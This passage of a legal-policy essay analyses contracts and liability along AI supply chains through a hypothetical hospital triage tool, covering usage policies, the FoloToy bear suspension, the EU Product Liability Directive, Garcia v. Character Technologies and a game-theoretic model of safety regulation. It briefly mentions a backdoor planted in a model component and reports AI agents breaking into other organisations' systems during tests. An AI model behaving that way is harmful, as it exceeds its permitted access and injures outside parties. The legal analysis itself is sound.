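C has to make sure its contract with D matches its contract with B. Under Anthropic's usage policy, someone with suitable training and the authority to change triage recommendations has to review each one before anyone acts on it. C isn't on site to do this, so it has to require D to do it and check that D has enough staff. If the night staff accept rankings without reviewing them, D's practice puts C in breach of its supplier's policy. C's uncapped indemnity would then cover a claim over the injury, because the claim would concern a forbidden use.

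The amounts have to match too. If C promises the hospital up to €5 million for injuries and can recover only €60,000 from B, C bears the difference. C should check for this gap before signing both contracts, so that it can insure against it, charge more, or accept less liability to D.

Duties are harder to match across contracts when a customer reaches a model through a cloud host. Anthropic's usage policy binds these customers, but its service terms exclude responsibility for the host's platform and state that changes to the platform may materially affect them. The supplier's restrictions therefore apply to the customer, but its promises of help may not. To get those promises, the customer would need a separate agreement with the supplier, or the host would need to repeat them in its own contract.

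### The FoloToy teddy bear

A case from November 2025 shows how a supplier can use its usage policy against an integrator. The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested four children's toys, including Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that the bear explained how to find and light matches, and discussed sex in depth when researchers prompted it. The researchers conceded that a child was unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. According to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025), they were surprised by how readily the toy continued and introduced new explicit topics.

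By 14 November, OpenAI had told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which ban any use that endangers or sexualises minors. OpenAI added in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* that the rules apply to every developer using its API and that it monitors and enforces them. The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* reports that FoloToy said it would take the bear off the market for a safety audit. AFP later found on FoloToy's website that the bear was running on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

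The suspension was quick and didn't require a court. It could also affect bears that families had already bought, since the toy depends on a model that someone else hosts. The maker of an open-weight model has no comparable power.

But although OpenAI monitors how developers use its models, outsiders discovered the problem, and only after the bear went on sale. FoloToy could then find another supplier. R.J. Cross, one of PIRG's researchers, called the removal of one product "a good step but far from a systemic fix". The policy also let OpenAI avoid the awkward question of whether the fault was in its own model, which had produced the words, in the toy's settings or in the choice of a general chatbot for small children. Under the policy, the developer is responsible for the use in every case, and the supplier decides whether there was a breach.

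Suspension is riskier for a hospital tool than for a talking bear. If B suspended C's access on a Friday night, D would lose its triage tool with patients in the waiting room. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for any losses from a suspension. C therefore needs a warning period in its contract, and D needs a way to rank patients without the tool.

### Bargaining power and the case for caps

Small integrators usually can't negotiate these terms. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, approved on 30 April 2026, gives an idea of what a stronger customer can get. The customer doesn't have to indemnify OpenAI, the fee cap on liability doesn't apply to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence, and OpenAI can't suspend the service merely because the customer broke a policy. Anthropic's 2025 terms for government buyers hold the customer to the usage policy in force at the start of the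 order, regardless of later changes.

Bargaining power doesn't explain all of this difference, since US law largely prevents federal agencies from promising open-ended indemnities. The government's version still provides the services "as is" and leaves the customer to judge whether the outputs are accurate. But it shows that a supplier can operate with a higher limit on liability for injuries when it has to.

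The argument for low caps is that they keep components cheap and available. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that B has 10,000 business customers, and that each year one in 1,000 of their products injures someone, at a cost to B of €2 million per injury. B would owe €20 million a year, or €2,000 per customer. C would barely notice an extra €2,000 on a bill of €60,000, but a customer that pays €500 a year to summarise meeting notes would have its bill rise to €2,500 to pay for risks it has nothing to do with. B might prefer to exclude medical uses altogether.

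This is a good argument against making every customer pay for unlimited liability, but a weaker one against offering a higher cap at a higher price to customers who need it, which B can do if it knows what they are building. Low caps also give B less reason to prevent harm. If B changes its model without warning and C's tool starts missing patients, €60,000 is a small penalty for B, and C couldn't have prevented the change. The cap is easier to defend for faults that C controls, such as a badly chosen cut-off.

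The argument for liability caps is strongest for A. A company that gives away its encoder earns no money from it to pay claims, and would probably stop publishing if it had to insure every user.

Customers can sometimes improve standard terms without negotiating individually. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced copyright indemnities for business customers around the end of 2023, when many companies were worried about lawsuits over AI outputs. The risk of injury may not create the same pressure, because most customers don't build products that could injure anyone.

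### Public templates

Model contracts could help companies that can't afford to draft their own. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers, and allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. In June 2026, Schnurr still described these terms as something the office might develop. He wants them to stay flexible because supply chains differ widely and change quickly, so rigid terms would soon be out of date.

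The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, last updated in March 2025, are for public bodies that buy AI systems, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses turn many of the AI Act's requirements into promises by the seller, but leave liability, intellectual property and payment to the rest of the contract. A public hospital could use them when it buys C's tool. C could borrow some of the wording for its agreement with B, but the clauses don't cover caps or indemnities, and C would have to check the wording against the 2026 amendment.

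### Five terms for B and C

B and C might agree on the following terms. The periods and amounts are examples, and the host would have to accept the terms that depend on it.

1. **Permitted use.** C may use the model to rank emergency patients if a nurse or doctor reviews every rank. B gives 12 months' notice before withdrawing this permission, unless the law requires it to act sooner. C can then invest in the tool without fearing a sudden policy change, and B can't claim later that it didn't know about the medical use.
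2. **A fixed version.** B keeps the agreed version available for two years, announces its replacement 90 days in advance, and runs both versions side by side for the last 30. C needs this time to repeat its tests.
3. **Warnings and records.** Each company tells the other within five working days if it finds a weakness that could affect patients. C stores the requests and answers, while B records which version and settings produced each answer and hands over this record within five working days of a serious incident. C needs the record in time for its own report under the AI Act. Dividing the records this way also avoids storing patients' notes twice.
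4. **Losses.** B pays up to €2 million for injuries to the extent that they result from an unannounced change or from a weakness it knew about and kept to itself. The ordinary fee cap applies to B's other failures. C covers claims against B over the tool, except for the share that B's own breach caused. Each company then pays mainly for what it could have prevented.
5. **Suspension.** B gives C ten working days to correct a suspected breach. It may act sooner if the law requires it or if continued use is more dangerous than an interruption, and it then telephones C first. The hospital needs time to switch to ranking patients by hand.

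B is most likely to refuse, or charge for, the higher limit in the fourth term. If it does, C should give up that limit before it gives up the fixed version and the records, which cost B much less and make it easier to prevent an injury or find its cause.

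## Who pays when someone is harmed

B and C can agree on how to share a loss, but liability law determines whether the patient gets any money, and from whom. In the EU, the main liability statute is about to change. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm that defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were careful. It explicitly counts software as a product, which lawyers disagreed about under the 1985 directive it replaces.

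### Where the new rules apply

The directive covers products first placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Older products stay under the 1985 rules. If C released its tool earlier but substantially modifies it after that date, even through a software update, the modified tool counts as a new product and the new rules apply.

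Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and most will probably be late. In late summer, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October, while Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. At least four of the 27 states are therefore ready, and others may have finished since the survey.

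A directive normally can't impose duties on a private company until a state has turned it into national law, so in a state that has missed the deadline, the patient could not sue C directly under the directive. Courts there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient might have a claim against the state for the delay.

### Which harms count

Only individuals can claim compensation, not companies or hospitals. They can claim for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work, and for the loss of data they don't use for work. Compensation covers financial losses such as medical bills and lost income, as well as pain and suffering as far as national law allows. Neither a contract nor a national law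 may cap what the injured person can claim.

Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination don't by themselves support a claim under the directive. Suppose the tool makes patients with dark skin wait longer than others. A patient whose appendix ruptures during the wait can claim compensation, but an equally mistreated patient who suffers no injury can't. Nearly all victims of biased hiring software also suffer no injury, so a rejected applicant usually has no claim under the directive and would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

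### When a triage tool is defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what this particular patient expected. Courts also consider foreseeable misuse, the effects of other products connected to this one, and, if a product is meant to prevent harm, any failure to do so. A recital in the European Union's directive gives the example of a smoke alarm. The triage tool is similar, since hospitals use it to keep urgent patients from waiting too long.

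One wrong ranking doesn't necessarily prove a defect, because nurses also miss urgent patients and nobody can expect a perfect tool. The patient has a better case if the tool misses 20% of urgent patients with dark skin and 10% of the others. C's own tests by skin tone could be the best evidence of that difference. Mentioning the problem in the manual wouldn't protect C, because a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

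A court may find a product defective just because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This rule could have more effect for software than for physical goods, because every hospital with version 3.2 has the same program, apart from its settings. A judgment in one patient's case could therefore help patients at other hospitals. C can still release an improved version without admitting a defect, because a better product doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective.

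### The maker of a component

As the manufacturer of the tool, C is liable for every defective component it built in. B is also liable if a defect in its model made the tool defective. The directive covers software however the supplier delivers it, so this holds even though C reaches the model over the internet.

The argument that downloaded weights are information, and therefore not a product, seems weak. The directive names AI systems as an example of software, and a component can be any intangible item integrated into a product. A supplier might still point out that the directive doesn't define software and that it excludes "mere source code".

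B escapes liability if it proves that the tool's defect is due to C's design or instructions. For example, C's design is at fault if a nurse writes only "see photo" and C's ranking rules treat the case as less urgent because the text contains nothing alarming. B could also use this defence if C asked for a version that gives very short answers and that version left out important symptoms. To prove this, B needs to keep the instructions it received and a record of which version it supplied. If each part works properly and only the combination is dangerous, C alone is liable under the directive, because no component was defective.

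Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose only after they had sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. B controls its hosted model, so it is liable if an update makes the model defective. C is probably liable too, because a manufacturer's control includes another company's updates if the manufacturer authorises or consents to them, and C's contract lets B update the model. C could owe the patient damages for a change it never heard about, which is another reason to insist on a fixed version.

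There is also a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, even with the most advanced knowledge available anywhere. C couldn't use it for poor performance on dark skin, because that is a well-known problem with image software. C would have a stronger case for a planted backdoor that detectors miss, but a court might still consider the backdoor discoverable if C could have compared its copy with A's original.

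States may limit or abolish this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### Open-source components

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Uploading a model to a public site is not commercial in itself, but it becomes commercial if the supplier charges for the model or requires users' personal data for anything except improving the software's security or compatibility.

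If C builds an exempt encoder into its tool, C, not A, is liable for the encoder's defects. The European Union reasons that C chose the encoder and was the only one of the two to place a product on the market.

Making the encoder free to download isn't enough for the exemption, because the directive also covers products that businesses give away. The exemption very probably applies if a university group publishes the encoder as part of its research, but probably doesn't if a company publishes it to attract customers for a paid version. Januschewsky, who develops software, expects the business context to matter more than the fact that the encoder is free, but isn't certain. A might also lose this exemption if its licence forbids medical use, as with the AI Act's exemption for open-source components.

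### Companies that modify a product

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. The directive takes the meaning of "substantial" from product-safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if the original manufacturer didn't foresee it in the risk assessment and it creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

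Hospital D could become a manufacturer in this way by moving the cut-off far outside the range that C assessed. D could then avoid liability only by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't affected, such as the encoder. Public funding wouldn't necessarily exempt D, because the directive treats products made for publicly funded services as having an economic character.

The rule could also apply to firms that have few duties under the EU AI Act, such as a company that fine-tunes a model and publishes it commercially without building a finished system. The Product Liability Directive has no equivalent of the Commission's one-third test for computing power. If the fine-tuning makes the model more dangerous in a way its first developer didn't foresee, the company may be liable for the resulting injuries, however little computing power it used.

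### Evidence and presumptions

The patient has to prove that the tool was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But the companies hold the relevant test results, logs and settings. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile data into a new document that the court can understand. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who attends a hearing.

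The court has to presume that the tool was defective in any of these cases:

- C fails to disclose the evidence.
- The patient shows that the tool breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The second presumption connects liability to the AI Act. Once the high-risk rules apply to triage in December 2027, C's failure to test or keep logs as the Act requires could help the patient win. The directive mentions products that lack logging functions required by law.

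A separate presumption applies when a case is excessively difficult to prove, in particular because of technical complexity. The patient then only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI works, or even why that makes the case difficult. The European Union gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity, so the triage patient has a good chance of meeting the difficulty condition. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

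C can rebut each of these presumptions. For example, it could show that a nurse had entered another patient's notes, then rerun the stored case with the correct notes to show that they produce an urgent rank.

The disclosure rules cover defendants and leave evidence from third parties to national law, which is an important gap for supply chains. A patient who sues only C gets C's records but may not get B's, which may be the only record of which model version produced the answer. The patient therefore has a reason to sue both companies, even though C is liable for the whole tool.

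The patient normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

### Dividing €400,000

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the whole sum from any of them, which is called joint and several liability. The company that pays can then recover the others' shares from them under national law, which is called recourse.

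Suppose the patient's damages are €400,000. A published its encoder outside any commercial activity, so the directive doesn't apply to it. B and C are both liable. After component-by-component testing to trace the fault's origin, a court sets their internal shares at 30% for B (€120,000) and 70% for C (€280,000).

If C is solvent, the patient can collect €400,000 from C, which then recovers €120,000 from B. The patient could also collect everything from B, which would recover €280,000 from C. Either way, C ends up paying €280,000 and B €120,000, but whoever pays first has to find the full €400,000 and risks that the other won't pay its share.

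Joint liability moves the risk of C's insolvency from the patient to B. If C is insolvent, the patient collects the full €400,000 from B. B can still claim €280,000 from C, but only alongside C's other creditors. If the creditors receive 10% of what C owes them, B gets €28,000 and bears €372,000. If they receive nothing, B bears the full amount, more than three times its share. If each company owed only its own share, the patient would receive €120,000 from B and little or nothing from C.

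The third case involves a special rule for small software makers. A company that integrates another firm's software can agree to give up its right to recover compensation from that firm if the firm was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. In EU law that generally means fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million, counting linked companies. If B qualifies and C has signed such a waiver, C pays the patient €400,000 and recovers nothing.

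The waiver doesn't bind the patient, who can still sue B. B would then pay €400,000 and could recover C's 70%, but the directive doesn't explicitly entitle B to recover its own 30% as well. A court might interpret the waiver as placing the whole loss on C. To be safe, B should also ask C for an indemnity.

| Situation | Patient receives | B finally pays | C finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is solvent | €400,000 | €120,000 | €280,000 |
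| C is insolvent and its creditors get nothing | €400,000 | €400,000 | €0 |
| B is small, C waived recourse, and the patient sues C | €400,000 | €0 | €400,000 |
| B is small, C waived recourse, and the patient sues B | €400,000 | €120,000, or €0 with an indemnity | €280,000, or €400,000 with an indemnity |
| B is small, C waived recourse, and C is insolvent | As much as B can pay | Up to €400,000 | €0 |

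In the last case, a waiver doesn't help B, and the claim could bankrupt it too. The directive permits states to set up compensation schemes for victims who can't collect from anyone, but doesn't require them to.

A's exemption also increases what C pays. Suppose the court found that 40 of C's 70 percentage points were due to the encoder. If A had supplied it commercially, A would owe €160,000 and C only €120,000. Because A is exempt, C owes the full €280,000 and has no recourse against A under the directive.

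It is less clear whether a large supplier can limit recourse by contract. The text gives more support to the view that it can, because the directive leaves recourse to national law and forbids limits on liability only "in relation to the injured person". The argument against this view is that a special rule for small companies would be pointless if everyone could already agree to a waiver. If a contract can validly cap the supplier's liability at 12 months of fees, or €60,000, C recovers that amount instead of €120,000 and bears €340,000. Large suppliers' standard terms could then have almost the same effect as the waiver that the directive allows for small ones.

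Hospital D isn't liable under the directive if it only used the tool, though the patient may be able to sue D for negligence under national law. If D's staff accepted the rank without looking at the patient, C still owes the full €400,000, because a third party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. C would have to seek a contribution from D under national law.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

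In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, such as a negligence claim against a hospital. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, required courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. People who sue over negligence, discrimination or financial loss now depend on national rules, which may not give them similar help.

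*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to bring back the withdrawn proposal. Socialists and Greens want a new proposal. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That reply doesn't really answer the case for compensation, because a regulator can fine C under the Act, but the patient doesn't receive the fine. The withdrawn proposal wouldn't have created a new right to damages either, but it would have made existing claims easier to prove.

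Some of the demand for a new law comes from incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when such experiments go wrong. The Product Liability Directive gives them little protection, because businesses can't claim under it and a model that is still being tested may not yet have been put into service.

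### The US rule on component parts

US courts often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* makes a component supplier liable in two situations:

1. The component is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm.

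The second rule has no equivalent in the EU directive. Suppose B's model is sound, but B's engineers spend three months helping C connect it to the encoder, and together they design a dangerous ranking rule. B could be liable under section 5. In the EU, it wouldn't be liable as a component manufacturer, because its component wasn't defective.

| Source of the defect | Liable under the EU directive | Liable under section 5 and ordinary US product law |
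|---|---|---|
| B's model is itself defective | B and C | B and C |
| C alone designs a bad ranking rule | C | C |
| B's model is sound, but B helps to design a bad ranking rule | C | C, and B if its participation was substantial |

A supplier doesn't usually become a substantial participant in integrating a part just by adapting it to a customer's needs. In a case about seats for 1995 Saturn cars, a federal court found that designing the seats together with the car maker wasn't enough alone to meet this test. Most components have to fit a finished product, so a looser test would cover nearly every supplier.

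All of this applies only if the AI counts as a product, which no general US statute settles. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* describes a trend of courts looking at a program's function and design instead of rejecting product liability claims because software is a service. Law professor Eric Goldman objects in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that product liability is for physical goods and should never apply to intangibles.

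### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known test of section 5 for AI was a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer III, in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app in which people talk with chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google.

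In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's allegations about Google. Character Technologies' founders had developed LaMDA, a conversational language model, while working at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, after employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into its words. The founders left that November and started their company. Garcia alleged that the model behind the company's app "was invented and initially built at Google". Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in 2023, and in 2024 it paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's model and the founders' return to Google.

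Google asked the court to dismiss the claims against it. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed Garcia to proceed on the theory that Google had made a component part, because Garcia had alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development. It wouldn't have been enough if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. Garcia alleged that the model's human-like manner was a defect that led the boy to trust what the model wrote.

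The judge also found substantial participation plausible, because Google had supplied computing power without which the app allegedly could not have existed. This is the weakest part of the order. Renting out specialised chips, even if they are essential to an app, doesn't obviously involve Google in the app's design, and it seems to involve less design work than developing car seats with a manufacturer. If supplying essential computing power were enough, B's cloud host could also be liable for the triage tool. The allegations about the model's origins connect Google much more closely to the supposed defect.

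Garcia could also proceed with a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The judge relied on the employees' warnings for knowledge and on the customised cloud services for substantial help. This could make it risky for a model supplier to ignore an internal safety report. Goldman points out that the court couldn't yet consider any evidence Google might have that someone fixed the problem after 2021.

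A Google spokesperson responded that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and denied that Google had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Matt Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, called the ruling historic because it meant Google could be liable for supplying the infrastructure.

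The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with several similar ones, and did not make the terms public. As a result, no jury or court decided whether Google had supplied a component, whether the app was defective or whether the app caused the boy's death.

### What the order established

When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at this stage, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could make the defendant liable. The order in *Garcia* therefore suggests that an injured person may have a valid claim against a company that builds a model, contributes it to another firm's product and knows of its dangers. The order isn't evidence that Google did any of this, and it doesn't bind other courts.

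Such a ruling still usually lets the plaintiff demand internal documents and question employees, and the defendant then faces the cost and publicity of a trial. Both give the defendant a reason to settle, so a supplier in Google's position may pay even if it would have won at trial.

Both sides have made the order sound broader than it is. The judge wrote that she was not prepared to hold that chatbot outputs are speech "at this stage", but Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, writes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* that she concluded they are not speech for constitutional purposes. Goldman worries that anyone who offers a language model for integration could now be strictly liable for any harm the finished product causes. He predicts that suppliers would respond by keeping their models for their own products, which would leave the market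 to a few large companies.

That reading goes too far, because both rules in section 5 require a defect and the judge explicitly excluded the mere use of similar public technology. But Goldman has a point about the defect the judge accepted. Language models normally sound human, and if that alone makes a model defective, nearly every supplier of such models has a defective component. A more careful test would be whether the supplier knew that the model was going into an app for teenagers.

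The order creates another difficulty for C. The judge treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims concern the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, and not the ideas or expressions in it. C's cut-off and ranking rules are clearly design. A sentence from B's model that wrongly describes a patient as stable is harder to classify, and a supplier could argue that the claim is about the words.

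### Proposals for US legislation

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for unsafe design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

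The bill would also restrict contracts in which developers unreasonably limit their liability to deployers. This goes further than the EU directive, which mainly protects the injured person. If a court considered a liability cap of 12 months' fees unreasonable, a hospital that had to pay a patient could recover more from its supplier. The effect on the contract between B and C is less certain, because C builds on B's system but also sells its own, and would probably be a developer too. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

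### Negligence, product liability or strict liability

Legal scholars disagree about what a victim should have to prove. Bryan Choi favours negligence, under which a company is liable if it failed to take reasonable care, because this standard focuses attention on the people who build and manage AI. Catherine Sharkey argues for product liability, which courts have adapted to new technologies before. Gabriel Weil would treat developing and deploying the most advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that developers would be liable even for harm that reasonable care couldn't prevent.

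The three rules would affect the triage patient as follows:

| Rule | What the patient has to show | If C tested carefully but the tool is defective | If the tool is as safe as anyone can expect but still misses the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | C or B failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | No compensation | No compensation |
| Product liability | The tool or a component was defective, and this caused the injury | Compensation | No compensation |
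| Strict liability without a defect | The tool caused the injury | Compensation | Compensation |

The difference between the first two is smaller in the US than it appears in the table. To prove a design defect there, the victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to showing that a careful company would have chosen it. The EU directive is further from negligence, both because it tests a product against what the public may expect and because of its presumptions.

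A negligence rule is hardest on the patient when the fault came from the supply chain. C might show that it ran every sensible test, and B might show that it couldn't have known how C would use the model. A court could then find that both acted reasonably, and the patient would get nothing even though the tool was unsafe. Product liability avoids this result by making C responsible for the whole tool.

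Weil's rule would also avoid disputes about defects, but he proposes it because the most advanced AI could cause more damage than any company can pay for. A triage tool doesn't pose that danger. If C had to pay for every urgent patient the tool missed, it would owe damages even where the tool did better than the nurses it assists, and hospitals might go back to a method that misses more patients. A court or legislature that adopted strict liability would therefore have to decide whether to apply it only to the developer of an unusually dangerous model or also to the companies that build ordinary products on that model.

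## Choosing whether to regulate suppliers, integrators or both

Liability rules mostly take effect after someone has been injured. A legislature that wants to prevent injuries can also set safety standards in advance for suppliers, integrators or both. The EU AI Act regulates both, but gives integrators by far the heaviest duties. Whether that is a good balance depends on what each company can do, and on how the others react when the law requires one of them to do more.

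### The company that can prevent harm most cheaply

A common principle is to put the duty on whichever company can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which legal scholars call the "cheapest cost avoider", a term associated with Guido Calabresi. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, proposes a similar approach. Regulators would ask who can address a risk most effectively, and how to give that company an incentive to do so while keeping the total cost low.

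In 1916, New York's highest court ruled on a case about a Buick with a defective wheel made by another manufacturer. It held that Buick couldn't sell the car without "subjecting the component parts to ordinary and simple tests". Neither the driver nor the local dealer knew much about how the car was made, so Buick was better placed to find the fault.

By that reasoning, C should test A's encoder. But a different company may be able to fix the encoder most cheaply, and which company that is may change as more products use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A could retrain the encoder on more photographs of dark skin for €60,000, while C could correct its own version for €20,000. C's correction is cheaper if only C uses the encoder for medical purposes. But if five companies do, correcting their versions separately would cost €100,000 in total, so it would be cheaper for A to retrain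 the encoder.

The principle does not identify a single company to regulate when both need to act. Suppose missed patients cause €300,000 of harm. A better encoder would prevent €100,000 of it and cost A €60,000. Better testing of the finished tool would prevent another €120,000 and cost C €40,000. C's precaution is the better value, so a legislature that looked only for the company that can prevent harm most cheaply would regulate C alone. It would then miss A's precaution, which is also worth taking because it would prevent €40,000 more harm than it costs.

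In theory, C could pay A to do its part. Being paid this way is realistic for B, which already has paying customers, but A and C have never been in contact, and C may not know that the photographs are missing.

### How a duty on one company changes the other's effort

A rule that covers only integrators may lead suppliers to do less to ensure safety. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks because they expect the restaurants to catch problems.

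Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse this with a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of how companies respond to each other's choices. In it, a general-purpose developer supplies a specialist, like B and C in the triage example. The steps are:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for B's model, for C's finished product, or for both.
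2. B and C agree on how to split the revenue.
3. B builds its model to a safety level s₀.
4. C adapts it and raises the safety level to s₁.
5. They share the revenue. If either company drops out along the way, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that matters to customers, and revenue rises in proportion to it:

B's profit = δ r s₁ − c₀ s₀²

C's profit = (1 − δ) r s₁ − c₁ (s₁ − s₀)²

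Here δ is B's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of B's and C's safety work. The costs are quadratic, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. The table shows what each company would do under different rules.

| Minimum safety level | B adds | C adds | Final safety | B earns | C earns |
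|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for C's product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 for C's product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for B's model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 for B's model and 1.00 for C's product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without any rule, C adds 0.25 whatever B has done, because further work would cost C more than its half of the extra revenue. If B does less, the product becomes less safe by the same amount and B loses revenue, so B has a reason to add 0.25 too.

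A minimum safety level of 0.40 for C's product lowers its safety from 0.50, the level it would reach without the rule, to 0.40. The rule lets B do nothing and leave C to reach the minimum alone. B saves its whole cost of 0.0625 and loses only 0.05 in revenue, which is half of the total drop of 0.10. C has to work harder than before but still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market.

Laufer and colleagues call this "backfiring". They prove that if the revenue split is fixed and both companies get a share, some minimum for C's product, set below the unregulated level, will backfire. With the numbers above, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a minimum of 0.50 or more can't backfire because the product has to be at least as safe as before.

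### Why standards for both companies can help both

In the last row of the table, each company must do twice as much safety work as it would choose to, and each earns more. Without rules, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue from it, so both do less than would be best for them together.

B and C can't easily solve this with a promise. Suppose they agree to add 0.50 each, and B goes first. C can then break its promise, add only 0.25 and earn 0.31 instead of 0.25. B would earn 0.13, less than if they had never made the agreement. B expects this, so it won't invest. If the law makes C keep its promise, B can invest safely. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" for this reason, and suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

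They also simulated almost 50,000 games in which the companies invest in both safety and performance. Regulating both companies sometimes increased safety and performance. This can happen when safety work makes performance work cheaper. For example, if C removes mislabelled photographs from its data, the tool may become both safer and more accurate on average. If safety and performance compete for the same money or staff, performance tends to fall instead. The proofs cover only safety, so the evidence for better performance is weaker.

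### What the result depends on

As the third row of the table shows, a strict standard for C's product alone produces the same final safety as standards for both companies. But B contributes just enough to keep C in business, and C makes no profit. Together the two companies earn 0.41 instead of 0.50, because C does too much of the work. So the argument against regulating C alone is strong if the standard is weak, but if the standard is strict, the argument is mainly about cost and who bears it.

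The effect on safety also depends on how the companies split revenue. The table keeps the split at half, although in the paper the companies negotiate it after they learn of the rule. Suppose they choose the split that gives them the largest total profit. With a minimum of 0.40, they would give B slightly less than 40%, so B would no longer gain from cutting its effort and safety would stay at 0.50. A minimum of 0.49 would still lower safety, but only from 0.50 to 0.49. The damage could therefore be small if companies can renegotiate, but a small integrator that has to accept B's standard terms can't.

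Several other assumptions may not hold for the triage tool:

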